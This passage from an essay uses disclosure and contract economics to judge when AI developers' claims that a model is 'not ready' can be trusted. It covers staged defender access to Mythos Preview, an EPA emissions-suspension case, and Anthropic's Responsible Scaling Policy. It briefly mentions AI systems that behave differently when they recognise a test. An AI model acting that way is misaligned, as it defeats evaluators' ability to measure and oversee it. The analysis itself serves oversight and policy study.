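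Publishing more pages does not solve the problem either. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a system card several hundred pages long can be in the same position.

### How "testing is not finished" hides a bad result

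A developer may also have no results yet. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about facts whose release would not harm the business. In the model economists now associate with him, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove that he has none. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and appear uninformed.

A developer can hide a poor result by saying "testing is not finished". To work out how much it can hide, we can treat quality as equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let q be the probability that the developer already has a reliable result. The developer wants to look as good as possible and cannot fake a result, so it will publish results above some cut-off, t, and hide those below it.

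A listener who hears only that testing continues faces two possibilities. With probability 1 − q the developer has no result, and its system is average, at 1/2. With probability qt it has a result below the cut-off, and those results average t/2. The expected quality of a silent developer's system is therefore

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

A developer whose result lies exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing or by hiding, so this expression has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

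qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

If there is a 50% chance that the developer holds a result, t is about 0.41. At 90%, it is about 0.24.

| Chance that the developer holds a result | Results it hides | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of the silent that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
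| 90% | below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Silence becomes rarer but more suspicious further down the table. At 50%, a developer with a poor result of 0.10 can stay silent, and listeners will estimate the result at 0.41. At 99%, the same developer does slightly better by publishing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the point in a more general setting that, for a given cut-off, silence is more likely to mean concealment when the speaker is more likely to be informed.

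An outsider can therefore reduce hiding by obtaining proof that the tests took place, without seeing any results. A dated log showing that a laboratory completed a named test on a named version of the system would be enough to remove the excuse, and it need not contain any dangerous prompts. In the table, such a log would move the developer from one of the upper rows towards the bottom one.

Letting outsiders see whether a developer has tested its system can discourage testing if the developer is free not to test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) studies a seller who pays to gather evidence and pays again to have it certified. If buyers can't see whether she has gathered evidence, she may gather it secretly, hoping to find good news to show them. If they can see, she may choose not to gather any, because buyers then have no reason to think she is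 hiding anything. In the model, buyers are never better off for being able to see this, and are sometimes worse off. The problem is less worrying for tests that a developer needs in order to build its AI system, but it is a real concern for expensive tests for rare dangers, which someone else may have to require.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that sellers who decide what information to generate are likely to choose simple pass/fail certificates, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard. A developer that wanted an excuse to wait could likewise choose a test that its system would fail.

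Even a genuine record can mislead if the developer decides where it begins. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a hedge fund that trades privately before admitting outside investors. The investors do not know when trading began, so the manager can cut off an early run of losses. A developer that published its classifier scores "since October" could have left out earlier scores in the same way. Jiang also finds that the manager will sometimes leave in early losses that he could have cut, and that these losses do not influence investors. Some bad news in a record therefore does not prove that the record is complete.

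Dye's explanation for silence, that a company may have no results to disclose, works badly for an AI company because everybody knows it has some test results. Smith suggests that the cost of disclosure is then the likelier reason. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that publishing a result costs the developer the equivalent of 0.1 on that scale. If developers with results below t stay silent, their results average t/2, so publishing a result of t is worthwhile only if t − 0.1 is at least t/2, which means t must be at least 0.2. Developers with results below 0.2 therefore stay silent, even though everyone knows that they have results.

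Outsiders rarely know what disclosure would cost a firm. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this cost as varying from firm to firm and known only to the firm itself. Dye's uninformed manager is the special case in which the cost is infinite. In this model, a silent firm may have a terrible result, or a fair one that would be expensive to reveal. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they also found that many firms volunteered bad news, which the classic models with no uncertainty about costs would rule out. OpenAI also volunteered bad news in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

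### When does delay itself count as evidence?

A developer that holds back a product gives something up, which can make its claim more believable than words alone would. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, whose 1973 paper, as Milgrom recounts, treated education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. Such a signal works only if an honest party gives up less by sending it than an impostor would.

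Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer gains 60 if people believe its system is unready, perhaps through goodwill from regulators or because a rival slows down in response. A developer whose system is ready loses 15 for each week it waits, because it could be selling a sound product. One whose system is unready loses only 5 a week, because accidents and refunds would use up most of the revenue from an early launch.

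The ready developer gains by pretending only if 15 times the number of weeks is less than 60, so the hold must be shorter than four weeks. The unready developer gains by waiting as long as 5 times the number of weeks is less than 60, or up to twelve weeks. Listeners will therefore be right if they believe a developer only after it has completed a hold of between four and twelve weeks. At exactly four weeks, a ready developer that pretends breaks even, so a cautious listener would ask for a slightly longer hold.

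It matters that the delay is completed. On the day a developer announces a six-week delay, it has lost nothing, and if people believe it at once, it can gain the 60 and launch the following Monday. Belief should therefore grow as the weeks pass. The window also depends on how much the developer gains from being believed. If a legislature is about to vote and being believed is worth 120, the window runs from eight to 24 weeks, and a six-week delay no longer shows anything.

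A shortage of computing power can make a hold useless as a signal. If the ready developer lacks the chips to serve many customers, it loses fewer sales by waiting, so each week may cost it 5 instead of 15. A false claim would then be worthwhile for up to twelve weeks, the same limit as for the honest developer, and no length of hold would separate the two. If the shortage cuts the weekly cost to 3, the ready developer can hold for up to 20 weeks, longer than the honest one. The suspicion that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked chips rests on this reasoning.

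A milder shortage only weakens the signal. If waiting costs the ready developer 8 a week, the window shrinks to between seven and a half weeks and twelve. If a shortage cuts both costs by the same proportion, say to 6 and 2, delay still separates the two developers, but only after ten weeks. A listener who doesn't know about the shortage will keep using the old window and accept a six-week hold that cost an impostor very little. The length of a hold is therefore poor evidence unless the listener has some idea of what the developer could have earned in the meantime.

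### Should defenders get a dangerous model first?

So far, a hold has meant that nobody outside the developer gets the system. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead gave selected organisations early access so that they had a head start over attackers. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask when such a staged release is worthwhile and how long it should last.

They set up a game with a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and commits to one of three policies. It can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after a fixed number of rounds. The defender and the attacker then race over a small number of software flaws, taking one action per round, where each round represents a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The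 defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine more weeks to install. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw.

A better AI model makes each step more likely to succeed in a given week. At the rates Landolt and colleagues use for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to find one flaw and build the exploit (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while a defender with the same model needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it needs about twelve weeks on average, which makes the race roughly even. This simple calculation leaves out attackers who learn from the patch, but it shows why a head start can matter more than the strength of the model.

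The full game supports this. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and barely changes the defender's losses. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer's best policy is to give defenders exclusive access to the new model for 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Attacks then fall to 0.27 per round. Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates of what each AI model can do, and giving defenders a head start remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on the pair of models.

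The general result is more convincing than the 168-day figure. The best head start falls from 24 rounds to 12 when the game has one flaw instead of two. Nobody has measured the success rates directly. They come from five simulated security experts, all versions of GPT-5.1 reading benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on the cost of delay. They chose a value from the range in which a temporary head start beats both extremes, although they report that this kind of head start remained the best policy for Mythos Preview at every cost they examined.

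They also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, and that the attacker wants only to do damage. Most importantly, the attacker must not have access to the new model at any point during the head start. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview shows that this is hard to guarantee.

Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla reportedly used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This partly answers Khlaaf's complaint about missing false-positive rates, because engineers usually fix only real flaws, but it doesn't show how many false alarms Mozilla discarded. Anthropic's partners had exclusive access to the model for about two months, much less than 168 days. That doesn't prove that Anthropic released it too early, because the June release came with safeguards,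 which the game does not include.

In the game, the developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus the developer's own cost of waiting. Society's payoff would be different. A developer counts sales lost to a rival as a cost, but for everyone else they may only mean a change of supplier. The developer may also give other people's losses less weight than the formula does. Halving the weight on the defender's welfare affects the developer's choice in the same way as doubling its cost of delay, which shortens the head start. Landolt and colleagues therefore warn that the window the developer chooses can be shorter than the social optimum.

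A developer that is short of chips loses little by waiting, so it might also restrict access for longer than society would like. The game does not include the other customers, besides defenders, who would benefit from an earlier release. Because the developer's choice depends only on the ratio of its concern for defenders to its cost of delay, an outsider who sees a long head start cannot tell whether the developer is conscientious or just loses little by waiting.

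### Mixed motives, honest mistakes and reputation

In the opening example, every hold was either genuine or not, but a developer can have two reasons that are each sufficient to hold a model back. Suppose that the outsider's original 60% consisted of a 40% chance that safety alone was holding the model back and a 20% chance that safety and a shortage of chips would each have been enough. The developer's statement and the laboratory's test fit both cases equally well, so the first case remains twice as likely as the second. After seeing both pieces of evidence, the outsider is 90% sure of a real safety cause but only 60% sure that fixing the fault would lead to a release. The 60% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether better safeguards will lead to a release.

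Grossman, Milgrom and Dye also assume that a seller with information knows what it means. A developer may have thousands of test results and still be unsure about its own system, especially if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that half of all systems are unready and that the developer's tests give the right result 80% of the time. Even a listener who is certain that the developer is reporting the result honestly should be only 80% sure that the system is unready. Better tests would raise that figure, but better incentives for honesty would not. The models above also treat the system's quality as fixed, while a real developer is repairing the system as outsiders wait.

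Companies deal with the same regulators and customers repeatedly, which can make them more candid than a one-off seller. Smith notes that managers may disclose bad news to build a reputation for being forthcoming, or because they fear lawsuits if they withhold it. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) includes a management that hides poor results only some of the time, in a market that knows how often. In the example with a 90% chance that the developer holds a result, if the developer always hides results below the cut-off, listeners infer a quality of 0.24 from its silence. If they think it hides such results only half the time, they infer about 0.30. A record of candour therefore leads listeners to judge a developer less harshly when it says that testing is not finished, even when it is hiding a very bad result.

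## Can deadlines and rewards make reports of readiness truthful?

The listeners in the last section could only interpret what a developer said or left unsaid, but a customer that pays the developer, or a government whose permission it needs, can decide in advance how to reward each answer. Economists have designed contracts that do this for projects whose progress only the people doing the work can see. These contracts combine deadlines, bonuses and sometimes a lottery.

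### Getting a firm to admit success

A developer may keep saying a system is unready after solving the problem. Curello and Sinander (2021) study this kind of delay in *Screening for Breakthroughs*. In their model, a breakthrough occurs at a random time, and only the agent sees it. The agent can prove the breakthrough at any time afterwards, but the principal cannot use it until the agent does so. In one of their examples, a firm discovers a way to cut its greenhouse-gas emissions that raises its production costs. The regulator wants the firm to adopt the method, but the firm would rather keep it secret.

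The regulator commits in advance to how well it will treat the firm before and after a report. In the simplest case, the best policy has a single deadline. Until then, a firm that has reported nothing gets the terms the regulator would choose if the old technology were the only one. After the deadline, a silent firm gets terms so much harsher that both sides would be better off with milder ones. Once a firm reports a breakthrough, it gets terms worth exactly as much to it as staying silent for ever would have been.

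Suppose the generous terms are worth 10 a year to the firm and the harsh ones 4. A firm makes its discovery when the years left before the deadline account for half of the value it places on the future. If it stayed silent, it would get 10 a year until the deadline and 4 a year afterwards, an average of 7, so the regulator gives it 7 a year for reporting. A firm that makes the discovery after the deadline gets 4 a year. Delaying the report never benefits the firm, because each extra year at 10 lowers the later reward by just enough to cancel the gain.

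The firm enjoys the generous terms only until it reports, and the regulator must then match whatever is left of them. Putting the generous terms first leaves less to match. Curello and Sinander show that a deadline beats every other schedule when each cut in the firm's welfare harms the regulator by the same amount. If further cuts do more harm as the terms get harsher, the regulator does better to worsen the terms gradually. Curello and Sinander compare the two schedules to unemployment benefits, which drop at a deadline in Germany and France but taper in Italy.

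The right deadline depends on when the regulator expects the breakthrough. A late deadline overpays firms that succeed early, and an early one is too harsh on firms that succeed late. Whatever the date, the harsh terms also apply to a firm that honestly reports having found nothing, because the regulator cannot distinguish it from one that is hiding a success.

### Progress that nobody can check

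Curello and Sinander's firm can prove its breakthrough, but a contractor halfway through a project often can't prove his progress. In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, Green and Taylor (2016) consider a project that needs two breakthroughs. The sponsor sees the second, which completes the project, but only the contractor knows whether the first has happened. He can also secretly spend the sponsor's money on himself, which slows the work. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reporting, most often in estimates and status reports.

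If the project needed only one breakthrough, the sponsor could set a deadline and pay a reward that depended on the completion date. If the project needs two, a contractor who still hasn't made the first as the deadline approaches knows that he will probably fail, so he stops trying. The sponsor would like to cancel the project at that point, but if it cancels whenever a contractor admits to having made no progress, every contractor will claim to have made some.

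Green and Taylor propose a soft deadline. The sponsor guarantees funding up to a certain date, then asks whether the contractor has made the first breakthrough. If he says yes, he gets a fairly short period to finish, with no extension. If he says no, he goes on probation, during which the sponsor may cancel the project at any moment, with a constant probability per unit of time. If he reports progress during probation, he gets the same short period to finish. Instead of drawing lots continually, the sponsor can secretly choose a random date at the start of probation and cancel then if the contractor has not reported progress.

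The short period is worth more to a contractor who is telling the truth. If each breakthrough takes four months on average and arrives at a constant rate, a contractor who already has the first has a 78% chance of getting the second within six months. One who lied about having the first has only a 44% chance of getting both in that time. A liar could also give up and misuse six months of funding, so probation must offer an honest contractor enough hope to make answering "no" better than lying. A contractor who has made progress has no reason to hide it, since the sponsor might cancel the project while he waits.

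Green and Taylor also find that the sponsor gains by making a progress report slightly burdensome to submit, for instance by requiring paperwork. The sponsor is worse off if the contractor himself is kept from knowing his progress.

### Invented setbacks and late ones

A contractor can also blame a delay on a setback. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024) study how a sponsor should pay a contractor who can invent setbacks or report real ones late. In their model, the contractor must work for a fixed period without a setback to finish the project, and each setback sends him back to the beginning. Setbacks happen at random, and only he sees them. The sponsor pays the running costs and observes only whether he delivers a working product.

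The contractor may stop work, divert the money and blame an invented setback. He may also delay reporting a real setback and divert the money in the meantime. Feng and colleagues show that a contract that just removes the gain from reporting a real setback late also removes the gain from inventing one.

The sponsor gives the contractor a time budget and promises a fixed fee on delivery plus a bonus proportional to the time left. If a setback leaves enough time to start again, the sponsor does nothing. If it leaves too little, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling the project without payment and extending the schedule by just enough to make completion possible. The sponsor treats every later setback the same way.

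An example shows how the bonus works. A government customer is paying a developer to repair a safeguard, which takes four weeks if nothing goes wrong. The developer has just finished, 12 weeks before the contract deadline. It can report "ready" now, or claim a setback and pretend to repeat the four weeks of work. Each week of pretending is worth 2 to the developer, because the customer pays for its engineers while they do something else. The fee on delivery is 10.

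| What the developer does | No deadline, fee only | Deadline in 12 weeks, fee only | Deadline, fee and a bonus of 3 per week left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports "ready" now | 10 | 10 | 46 |
| Invents one setback, then reports | 18 | 18 | 42 |
| Invents two | 26 | 26 | 38 |
| Invents three | 34 | 34 | 34 |

Without a deadline, each invented setback adds 8, so the developer never reports. A deadline limits the damage, but the developer still waits until the last day. It reports at once only if the bonus for each week saved exceeds the 2 it could gain by pretending. In Feng and colleagues' contract, the bonus exactly equals that gain, because a larger bonus would cost the sponsor money without making the reports more honest.

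Suppose the developer suffers a real setback with three weeks left, and the repair still takes four weeks. If the deadline is firm, the developer can't finish in time, so it will pretend to work for three weeks and collect 6. If the customer always grants an extension, the developer can claim another setback whenever time runs short and keep collecting 2 a week forever.

A lottery avoids both outcomes. The customer could extend the schedule to four weeks with a probability of three quarters and otherwise cancel. A developer that reports the setback immediately and then does the repair can expect 7.5, three quarters of the fee, provided nothing else goes wrong. If it pretends to work for a week first, only two weeks are left, and the customer should cut the chance of an extension to a half. The developer would expect 2 from pretending and 5 from the fee, or 7 in all. Because the chance of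 an extension falls as time passes, the developer does best to report the setback at once.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a sponsor must sometimes accept overruns and cancellations to get honest reports, so these are not always signs of bad management. The sponsor may extend a project many times and still cancel it.

The sponsor must also be willing to cancel the project if the lottery results in cancellation, even though by then it would prefer to let the contractor continue. If it cannot commit to this, the project is worth less to it. Feng and colleagues find that it should then allow more time at the start, so that the contractor is more likely to finish before the lottery is needed.

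### What changes when the product is an AI system?

None of the developers in the 2026 cases had a contract like these for its repairs. Anthropic chose its own delay of at least six weeks before pretraining and reserved the right to extend it. That looks like a soft deadline, except that nobody outside the company had promised a bonus for finishing early or could cancel the project if it kept slipping. A government could do these things if it were buying the system or if the developer needed its permission to continue. A delay can serve as a signal even if no outsider has such power.

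A government might also struggle to use a lottery, because officials would have a hard time defending a decision to cancel a valuable project based on a random draw. Green and Taylor point out that research funders get some of the same effect by being vague. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, reserves the right to withhold future payments from researchers who fail to file reports, but doesn't say when it will. An AI regulator could do the same, although companies would reasonably complain that they couldn't plan.

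A more serious difficulty is that someone who relies on a misuse classifier can't see the attack that will eventually defeat it, whereas the sponsor of an office building can see whether people are able to work in it. Curello and Sinander note that their results still hold without formal proof that the new technology works if the principal observes its own benefits as they arrive, because it can then try the technology briefly and see. A brief trial can't reliably detect rare harms. If a faulty safeguard has a 2% chance of causing a visible incident each month, six months will pass without one about 89% of the time.

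When nobody can tell on delivery whether a safeguard works, the bonus that discouraged the developer from inventing setbacks also encourages it to report "ready" too early. In the example above, suppose the developer has 12 weeks left and still needs four weeks for repairs. It earns 34 if it does the repairs, and 46 if it falsely reports "ready" today and nobody notices. If it gets nothing when caught, the customer has to catch more than 26% of such lies to make them unprofitable.

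The developer is more tempted to lie near the deadline. After a real setback with three weeks left, an honest report was worth 7.5 to the developer, while a false "ready" would earn 19 if it succeeded. To deter lying, the customer would now have to catch about 61% of false reports. If the contract paid only a flat fee and left plenty of time, the developer would gain nothing by lying, so even a small chance of being caught would deter it.

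In the three models, haste harms only the parties to the contract. A sponsor who accepts bad software wastes its own money. But if an AI developer releases a dangerous system too early, the harm may fall on people outside the contract, so a contract that suits both parties can still be bad for everyone else.

Competition makes this worse, since a developer that releases first may win customers from its rivals. In effect, the market already pays a bonus for early delivery. A bonus from a regulator would add to the same pressure, unless the developer had some reason to wait.

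Curello and Sinander also assume that the agent can't use the breakthrough without the principal's knowledge. But an AI developer can tell a regulator that a model is unready while its own engineers use it every day. The developer would then gain more from silence than the regulator realised, and a reward meant to make reporting just worthwhile would be too small.

### A deadline for evidence

A regulator could set a deadline for evidence without setting a release date. By the deadline, the developer would have to submit the results of agreed tests on a named version of the system and a record of the faults it had found and repaired. It would receive the same fee whether the results were good or bad, so falsely claiming that the system was ready would earn it nothing extra, and it could admit a late setback without losing the fee.

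Deadlines and rewards change what a developer can gain by cheating, but don't remove the opportunity to cheat. A developer might run the tests carelessly or leave out an embarrassing version, so the agreement would have to specify the tests and the versions. A deadline for evidence also makes it harder for a developer to claim that it has no results yet, which is the innocent explanation for silence in Dye's model.

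A company paid equally for good and bad results has little reason to finish the repair. The regulator could withhold part of the reward until the safeguard had worked for some time. Feng and colleagues describe a model by Varas in which a contractor can secretly produce a bad product quickly instead of a good one slowly, and the sponsor delays payment to gather evidence of quality. For AI, the delay would have to be long enough for faults to show. If the chance of a visible incident were 2% each month, the regulator would have to wait almost three years for an even chance of seeing one. Delayed payment therefore works much better against common faults than against rare catastrophes.

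The regulator must also choose the penalty for missing the date. It should not let the developer go ahead without the evidence, because a company that wanted to release would then benefit from being late. It could limit internal use or suspend further training until the developer provided the evidence. Like the harsh terms in Curello and Sinander's policy, those limits would also burden an honest developer, but they wouldn't allow the release of an untested system.

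### The carmakers who said they could not be ready

In 1972, American carmakers had to prove to a regulator that they needed more time to meet new emissions limits. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act at the end of 1970 to require that 1975 model-year cars emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models were allowed to. No one knew how to do this yet, and Congress meant to force the industry to find out.

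The Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year. Its head, William Ruckelshaus, first had to find that a suspension was essential to the public interest, that the company had made all good-faith efforts, that the company had established that effective technology was not available, and that other information, including a study by the National Academy of Sciences, did not indicate that it was available. Congress thus treated the state of the technology and the company's efforts to improve it as separate questions. It had reason to ask about effort because the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls, in a case the carmakers settled.

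Ruckelshaus refused the suspension in May 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler challenged his decision in court. The EPA had data on 500 test cars, but only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the law required cars to meet them. Ruckelshaus adjusted the data for fuel, wear and replacement parts, and predicted that the companies could meet the limits by 1975.

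In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal, writing for the appeals court, held that the carmakers had to produce evidence that they couldn't comply, because they had the data on their own cars. They had done so. Ruckelshaus could answer with a prediction, but he then had to show that his method was reliable, because he knew this and the companies did not. The companies had to show only that the technology was more likely than not unavailable, rather than prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

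The EPA's method proved weak. It predicted that the emissions of Ford's cars would fall as they aged, whereas the Academy had assumed that emissions would rise to two and a half times their early level. For General Motors, the agency combined the exhaust of a car without a catalytic converter, a device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases, with the performance of converters tested mainly on Fords. Its forecast for the three big companies was therefore based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

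Leventhal also compared the consequences of the two mistakes. If the EPA wrongly granted a suspension, the air would be dirtier than necessary for a year. The Academy expected the effect to be small, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. If the EPA wrongly refused, the companies might be unable to sell enough cars, and about one in seven American jobs depended on the industry. People might also keep their older, dirtier cars for longer.

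George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that a wrong refusal was the safer mistake because the agency could correct it later by relaxing the limits. Leventhal answered that a late relaxation would punish the company that had made the most progress. Ford appeared to be ahead, and its cleaner cars would cost more and probably drive worse. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last moment to save Ford's rivals, Ford would have spent money on changes that made its cars less attractive. A company that expected this would have a reason not to get ready first.

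He concluded that wrongly refusing a suspension was the more dangerous error, and this influenced how much evidence he demanded from the EPA. The court sent the case back and gave the agency 60 days to reconsider, rather than granting the suspension itself. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge the EPA's calculations. He would have told the agency to let the companies challenge its methods and cross-examine witnesses before it decided.

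Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension on 11 April 1973, in a decision printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). He also set temporary limits, with stricter ones for California.

| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Federal limit for 1974 cars | 3.0 | 28 |
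| Temporary limit for 1975, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 |
| Temporary limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

By then the technology looked much better. Six cars in General Motors' latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. At that point, three met the original limits and two more almost did. In a new analysis, the EPA found that carmakers could be confident of meeting the limits with models that made up 66% of the industry's sales. The figure was 93% for General Motors, 55% for Ford and zero for Chrysler.

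Ruckelshaus worried most about production. The industry would have to make more than ten million converters in the first year, without its usual trials. He said he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from the carmakers, because they wanted more time. But two firms that made converter parts said the same, although a delay would lose them sales. A regulator assessing an AI developer's claim could look for witnesses who would lose from the delay, such as cloud providers or customers who had already paid for access.

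His solution was to require converters on all passenger cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market. He expected most models elsewhere to meet the looser limits without converters, but carmakers fitted them to most of the 1975 cars they sold in the United States. This suggests that mass production went better than carmakers had feared. It doesn't show that they could have met the original limits on time, because the 1975 cars were sold under the temporary ones.

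Chrysler's case shows why the Act made effort a separate test. In each of the previous three years, the company had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors. Even relative to its size, it had spent only about a third as much. Ruckelshaus acknowledged that smaller companies might find research harder to pay for, but he was "seriously troubled" by the figures. A company that spends too little on a repair can truthfully say that the repair isn't finished. The same would be true of an AI developer that assigned only a few engineers to its classifiers.

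The EPA could also compare manufacturers. Chrysler could hardly argue that the limits were impossible for everyone when General Motors was close to meeting them and every Honda the agency tested with the company's new engine had met them easily. Such comparisons work only if rivals are competing to be ready, and the conspiracy suit of 1969 had alleged that carmakers were not. An AI regulator would face the same problem if the leading developers agreed to slow down together, even for good reasons, because no company would then be far enough ahead to expose another's false claim that it was not ready.

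Leventhal's comparison of errors does not transfer directly to AI either. He could favour delay because an extra year of pollution seemed to do fairly little harm. The argument for delay is at least as strong when a developer asks for more time before releasing a dangerous model. It is much weaker when the developer already uses the model internally and wants more time before outsiders test it, because the delay then prolongs a risk that outsiders can't measure. Ruckelshaus could also experiment in California with less danger, because a car whose converter failed still ran normally and polluted more, whereas a misuse classifier that fails even once may let somebody get help with an attack.

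## When do promises made in advance make a claim checkable?

A developer can also bind itself by writing down, before a test, which results would stop it and which would let it go ahead. Amodei did not do this for the classifiers. His position amounts to "we will release when our classifiers meet our standard", a rule only Anthropic can apply because only Anthropic knows the standard.

### What to fix before the result is known

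If the developer does not name the test in advance, it can choose one after seeing the results. Suppose there are five tests with independent results, and a poor classifier has a 20% chance of passing each. It will pass at least one of them 67% of the time, and the developer can announce that pass. A developer that wants to wait can announce a failure instead. Even a good classifier that passes each of ten independent tests 90% of the time will fail at least one 65% of the time.

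For the same reason, the developer has to set the pass mark and the size of the test before seeing the score. A classifier with a true detection rate of 85% has about a one in ten chance of reaching a 90% pass mark on a test of 100 harmful conversations. With seven attempts, each on fresh conversations, it has a roughly even chance of passing at least once. It would almost never pass a test of 2,000 conversations.

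If a promise doesn't name a version, the developer can test one classifier and ship a cheaper one, or keep citing a failure that its engineers have since fixed. The promise also needs a date, because without one the claim that a system is "not yet" ready can never be false.

Somebody also has to judge the result. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on what Anthropic believes, so no outsider could show that the company had broken it. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong.

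Finally, the developer has to say what will happen if the system fails and what will happen if the developer drops the rule. Otherwise the easiest response to a bad result is to drop the rule just before publishing the result. The table shows the promise about the classifiers rewritten with invented numbers.

| What it fixes | The rewritten promise |
|---|---|
| Test | A named outside laboratory collects 2,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless conversations and never shows them to the developer |
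| Pass mark | The classifier flags at least 90% of the harmful conversations and at most 1% of the harmless ones |
| Version | Classifier 7.2, guarding model M; a change to either requires a new test |
| Date | The laboratory tests on 15 January and every four weeks after that, and publishes every score within three days |
| Judge | The laboratory marks the test; the developer pays in advance and cannot block publication |
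| If the classifier fails | No outside customer gets model M, and at most 50 named employees use it |
| If the classifier passes | The developer releases model M within 30 days or publishes its new reason for waiting |
| If the developer abandons the rule | It loses $500 million that it has placed with a trustee |

Developers rarely promise what they will do if the classifier passes its test, but such a promise is the only line in the table that helps check their stated reason for the delay. If the classifier passes and the developer still doesn't release the model, the classifier was not the only obstacle.

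The forfeit has to be large because the companies have large revenues. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $50 million in less than seven hours. If releasing a model a month early raised that month's revenue by 5%, the company would gain about $280 million, so a forfeit smaller than that would not deter it.

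### Which of Anthropic's conditions can outsiders measure?

Anthropic's main written promises about safety are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that it first published in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains many exact numbers, but most of them concern reports.

| Promise in version 3.4 | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
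| Publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months | Yes, with a calendar |
| Show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees | Only through those employees or a reviewer |
| Keep the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the original ones | In principle, by attacking both versions in the same way, but this needs access to both |
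| Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic has a significant lead, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk | No: Anthropic judges the capability, the lead and the argument |
| Delay such a model until its safeguards match those of rivals, if all the rivals close to having one have strong safeguards | No: Anthropic judges its own safeguards and everyone else's |

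The promise about classifiers comes closest to a measurable condition for release because it sets a comparison with something that already exists. But Anthropic does not name the attacks it would use for the comparison, and it says it cannot give guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

A model counts as highly capable once it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It does so if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research, and looked likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so a usual gain of ninefold a year would become 81-fold.

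The second route sounds measurable, and METR has measured something close to it. Its review found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which is right at Anthropic's threshold. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well to both sides of the threshold, with around 80% of the speed-up likely to come from the company's own use of AI. METR's measure is also narrower than the policy's, which covers AI capabilities in aggregate and compares them with progress made without much help from AI. METR's figure therefore does not show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, and deciding whether it has still takes a lot of judgement, even though the rule contains a number.

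Crossing the threshold would not by itself require Anthropic to delay anything, because neither of the delay promises applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. That may well be the usual case. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must also approve it. Once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

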